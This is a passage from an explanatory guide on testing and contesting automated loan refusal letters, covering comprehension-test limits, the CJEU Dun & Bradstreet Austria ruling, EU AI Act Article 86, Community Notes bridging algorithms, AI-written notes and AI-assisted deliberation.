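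The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the lender needs to detect. With the numbers below, the lender has a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They assume that each person judges five wrong letters and that the same person's judgements are somewhat alike (a correlation of 0.2).

| Fall in wrong letters accepted | People needed per version |
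|---|---|
| From 50 to 30 per cent | About 35 |
| From 50 to 40 per cent | About 140 |
| From 50 to 45 per cent | About 560 |

A sensible plan would include 140 applicants and 35 loan officers per version. The lender may have only a dozen auditors and engineers, so it should test all of them and report counts, such as "7 of 12 did not notice the wrong threshold", because a percentage would look more precise than it is.

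Before seeing any results, the lender should write down which ones would stop the release. It could use these limits, applied to each group separately:

| Result | Limit |
|---|---|
| Wrong letters accepted | The top of the 95 per cent confidence interval is above 20 per cent |
| Correct letters rejected | More than 20 per cent |
| Comparison with the current version | People accept at least 10 points more wrong letters |
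| Belief that correcting the missed payment would get the refused applicant a loan | More than 10 per cent |
| Groups too small for percentages | More than two people miss the same error |

Using the top of the interval makes the first limit harder to pass with a small group, because the result is more uncertain. The new letter would pass if 140 applicants accepted about 16 per cent of wrong letters or fewer, but with 35 loan officers the figure would have to be about 12 per cent. The limit on rejecting correct letters stops a version from passing just because it makes people suspicious of everything. Neither a better clarity rating nor a good result in another group should make up for failing any of the limits.

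These limits are a matter of judgement and should depend on the harm an unnoticed error can do. If one letter in a hundred is wrong and applicants accept a fifth of the wrong letters, 100 of every 50,000 applicants will believe an error. A lender that can reverse its mistakes might tolerate that, but a hospital using the same test for drug doses should not.

The lender should repeat the test whenever it changes the formula, the wording or the chatbot's model. Between tests, it can plant an occasional error in loan officers' cases if the officers have agreed to this and it removes the error before anyone receives a decision. It should never plant errors in letters to real applicants.

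## Settling disagreements between groups of readers

Every group of readers can pass a comprehension test on a loan refusal letter and still disagree about it. An applicant who understands the letter may say her score is wrong, while the loan officer says it is right. The lender has to find out what they disagree about before trying to settle it, because disputes over facts, meanings and values need different remedies.

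### Three disputes about one score

| Dispute over | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The applicant says she never missed a payment, and the bank's record says she did. | Check the payment records and correct whichever account is wrong |
| Meaning | The applicant reads 26 as a 26 per cent chance of repaying. The loan officer reads it as points towards 40. | Put a definition next to the number |
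| What should count | An advice centre says that time in the job should not affect a score. The lender says it should. | A decision, with reasons, by somebody entitled to make it |

A mediator can sort most disputes by asking two questions. The first is what evidence would change each side's mind. If both sides name the same evidence, such as a bank statement, they disagree about a fact. The second is whether they still disagree after restating their positions without the disputed word or number. If they don't, they were arguing about meaning. Many arguments over the "main reason" for a refusal are of this kind, because each side is making a different comparison.

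People who agree on the facts and definitions may still disagree about what should count. Evidence can inform that argument without ending it. Repayment records might show that people who have been in a job for longer repay more often, but not whether that justifies giving young workers lower scores. A lender that mistakes one type of dispute for another will offer a remedy nobody asked for, as Amsterdam did when it changed Smart Check's inputs for a council that wanted the project stopped.

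One complaint can contain all three disputes. "My score is unfair" might mean that the missed payment never happened, that 26 looks like a mark out of 100, and that two points a year is too many. The lender should answer each part separately.

### The €10 phone contract

Review and appeal are suited to disputes over facts, because a reviewer with access to the records can check them. The leading European case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025, C-203/22), shows how long it can take an affected person to get such a check. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

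The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information suggested her credit standing was very good. It therefore couldn't explain the refusal, and she couldn't tell whether the company had used wrong data, a different calculation or a different idea of "very good".

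Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything further, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused on the ground that the company had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

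- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

The Vienna court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must provide an explanation even if its system is complex.

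The judges reasoned that the right exists so that people can effectively contest automated decisions, as the GDPR allows, and that they can't do this without understanding the reasons. A formula with a hundred terms would be complete and accurate, but CK might not have been able to tell from it which of her details to dispute. The ruling concerns complex formulas, so it doesn't settle whether a sum as simple as the invented lender's would be enough by itself.

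The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so the company could still pick the least revealing of several. In CK's case, it would also fail to explain why the assessment she received seemed to differ from the real one. The judges therefore added that the company has to explain any actual difference between the two.

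### Who weighs a trade secret

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled this out because the interests have to be weighed case by case, and a country can't fix the result in advance.

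Suppose the invented lender claims that its weights are secret. It would send the authority the formula, the applicant's data and perhaps other applicants' scores. The authority could withhold the other applicants' scores and still let her see a counterfactual. Whether to show her the points she received is harder to decide, since they would reveal the weights. The authority would have to consider whether she could contest the refusal without them, and what a competitor could do with the three weights. Even if it decides to protect the weights, she should still receive some information.

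*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the EU, states that the Court does not decide the dispute itself. The case went back to Vienna more than five years after CK won her first ruling. Few people would persist that long over €10 a month, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that readers accept a system's outputs.

Appeals can also hide how many people a mistake affects. If a bank has wrongly recorded missed payments for 300 customers and one of them appeals, the reviewer may correct her record and leave the other 299 wrong. The lender should record the cause of every successful appeal and search for other cases with the same cause. A reviewer who checks only whether the lender followed its formula will also miss any unfairness in the formula, and would confirm the score of 26 even if the advice centre were right about time in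 the job.

### Article 86 and its uncertain date

CK's right applies only to fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act can also help when a loan officer bases the decision on a system's output. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The company that built the system doesn't have to answer the person, but it must give the organisation the information needed for an answer. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

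On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as originally planned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has moved the obligations for this type of high-risk system to 2 December 2027. But the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

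Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed Section 1. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply. An applicant therefore can't be sure of succeeding under Article 86 before 2 December 2027, but the GDPR right that CK used is already in force.

### Notes that opposing sides find helpful

Settling a dispute over meaning often requires a text that groups who distrust each other will accept. A majority vote would let the larger group choose the text alone. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, once relied on majority voting. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), a "bridging" algorithm replaced it in March 2022. The algorithm favours notes that people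 who usually disagree with each other find helpful.

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and leniency is how far one rater departs from it. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the algorithm calculates from who agrees with whom, not from what raters say about their politics. If a rater and a note have viewpoints with the same sign, the product of those viewpoints is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other terms don't explain.

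Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. The constant is 0.2 and nobody is especially lenient.

| | Helpful to the 80 | Helpful to the 20 | Total support | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

For note A, the formula has to give 1 for the larger group and 0 for the smaller one, so 0.2 + helpfulness + viewpoint = 1 and 0.2 + helpfulness − viewpoint = 0. Solving these gives a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5. Note B's average rating is 0.8 in both groups, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.4, only note B passes, although 80 out of 100 people support each note.

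X's main rule is close to this example. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), to be published, a note must have a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass further tests, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Note A meets neither the helpfulness nor the viewpoint condition. Since November 2025, a second model has also been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. A note's status can change for two weeks before X locks it.

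### Notes that too few people have rated

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every note's helpfulness towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to each note. With 100 real ratings, note B's 0.6 becomes 0.6 × 100 ÷ 109 = 0.55, which still passes. With ten ratings in the same proportions, its helpfulness would be 0.6 × 10 ÷ 19 = 0.32, and X would not publish it, because note B needs at least 18 ratings to pass.

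The penalty stops a few friends from getting a note published, but it also means a note can fail without anyone objecting to it. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had met all the main model's other conditions. A third of them would have reached 0.40 if they had kept receiving similar ratings. Of those that were at least 180 days old, 44 per cent received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. X publishes about 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared.

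Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if the ratings behind it are stronger, on eight measures, than those behind at least five notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had published. Among ratings from users whom X had shown notes at random, 85.8 per cent called the added notes helpful, compared with 90.8 per cent for the notes X had published. Under the rule, a single hostile account could block 5.6 per cent of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4 per cent, but five accounts working together could get 17.7 per cent of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0 per cent.

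### How AI-written notes have done

AI systems have been able to propose notes on X since September 2025, but people still rate them. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. In their model, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 among both neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. Li and Bakker describe this as an advantage across the political spectrum, which somewhat overstates the result because the difference among right-leaning raters is so small.

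X nevertheless published a smaller share of the AI notes (13 per cent) than of the human notes (18 per cent). The AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, a median of 22 compared with 51 for the human notes. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated helpfulness using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference is statistically significant but small, and 71 per cent of direct comparisons by the same rater were ties.

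Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources, but they also more often marked them as not needed (37 per cent against 26 per cent). The AI writer had sometimes corrected jokes, satire or personal opinions as if they were factual claims.

X's own AI writer works on a much larger scale. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in June 2026 the AI writer wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those published, while using only 22 per cent of the ratings. On 42 per cent of the posts with a published note, all the proposed notes came from AI.

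These figures measure approval, not accuracy. An earlier study that Miller and colleagues cite found 97 per cent of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it came out before AI writers joined. X's AI writer uses models trained on what contributors have found helpful, and it deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, though it could also remove an accurate but unwelcome note before most raters have seen it.

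### True notes that only one side likes

Bridging protects a minority from the majority's favourite text, but it doesn't help the minority publish its own. In the example, a note that pleases all of the 20 and none of the 80 has a helpfulness of 0.3, the same as note A, even if the 20 are right.

Suppose the 80 are lending staff, the 20 are refused applicants, and the note reads, "This formula gives fewer points to people who have recently started a job." Anyone can confirm this from the formula. If all 20 applicants but only 8 of the staff find the note helpful, the average ratings are 1 and 0.1, so its helpfulness is 0.35 and it fails. Yet 80 per cent of each group might find a vaguer note helpful, such as "Many factors can affect a credit score," and that note would pass. *Community Notes* (2025) describes the same weakness on X, where bridging may neglect claims that are verifiably true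 or false but contentious.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, used simulated raters and notes to estimate how many helpful notes the algorithm withholds. When every rater rated every note, it withheld only 1.3 per cent of them. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it withheld more than 40 per cent under all the conditions tested, even though every rater was honest. When about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it published no helpful notes. The simulations assume that each note has a true helpfulness, which nobody can observe on X, so the percentages may differ there.

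Columbia Journalism Review describes a real campaign against a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note earned "helpful" status within about three hours. The account that had posted the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, though other raters may also have affected the result.

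The lender could use a simpler version of bridging to choose a definition of "score" for its letters. It already knows who is staff and who is an applicant, so it doesn't need to infer viewpoints. It could ask both groups to rate several definitions and keep only those that at least 60 per cent of each group find helpful. Someone should first remove any false definitions, because both groups could still find them helpful.

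### Drafting a statement together

Ratings let people choose between texts, but not answer each other's arguments. For disputes over what should count, people may need to hear one another's reasons before they can say what they would accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator on small groups in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in four steps:

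1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system selects the winner of this simulated vote.
3. The members read the selected statement and write criticisms of it.
4. The model drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the members judge the result.

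More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. Group members preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were participants chosen at random, so the result doesn't show that the system can replace a professional. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

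Later systems apply the same idea to Community Notes. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a model combine several proposed notes into one and select the version most likely to appeal to a diverse set of raters. Participants recruited for an experiment preferred the combined note to the best existing note 75 per cent of the time, though they may have been less invested in the subject than the people who rate notes on X. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. X's AI model, Grok, drafts a note on a flagged post and revises it repeatedly in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions.

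All these systems reward statements that people will endorse, and a statement can win endorsement by leaving out the points people disagree on. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so it can write a clear and balanced summary that repeats a mistake the whole group shares.

Suppose the lender asks five people whether time in the job should count. Four say yes. The fifth, a debt adviser, has noticed that the software resets a person's time in the job to zero when another company takes over their employer. The AI mediator drafts, "We agree that time in the job is relevant and that unusual cases deserve care." All five could sign this, because the adviser might take "unusual cases" to cover her point.

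But her point was factual, and it can determine whether someone gets a loan. An applicant who earns €3,000, has worked in the same place for nine years and has missed no payments should score 30 + 18 = 48 and be approved. If a takeover two years ago reset the applicant's employment record, the software gives a score of 30 + 4 = 34 and the lender refuses the loan. The agreed statement would present this error as an opinion, which the lender could acknowledge without fixing anything.

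### Keeping a correct minority visible

The lender can prevent much of this by separating out the factual claims before any vote or discussion. An engineer can test the adviser's claim by running one case, and if the software does reset the years, it doesn't matter that four out of five people hadn't noticed. Once the error is corrected, the group can discuss how much time in the job should count.

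For the questions that remain, the lender should publish the number of people who disagreed and their reasons, in their own words rather than the AI's. The final vote should be anonymous, since a joint decision can hide what members think, as it did in the Austrian groups. If the group splits over whether two points a year is fair, two clear statements are more useful to the decision-maker than one vague enough for everyone to sign.

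Decisions should also stay open to new evidence. The lender could promise to reconsider a settled question whenever someone produces a case that contradicts a factual claim in the agreed text, even if few people support her. The debt adviser, for example, could reopen the question with just one applicant's employment contract and refusal letter. A request based only on a change of opinion would need more support, so that decisions aren't constantly reopened.
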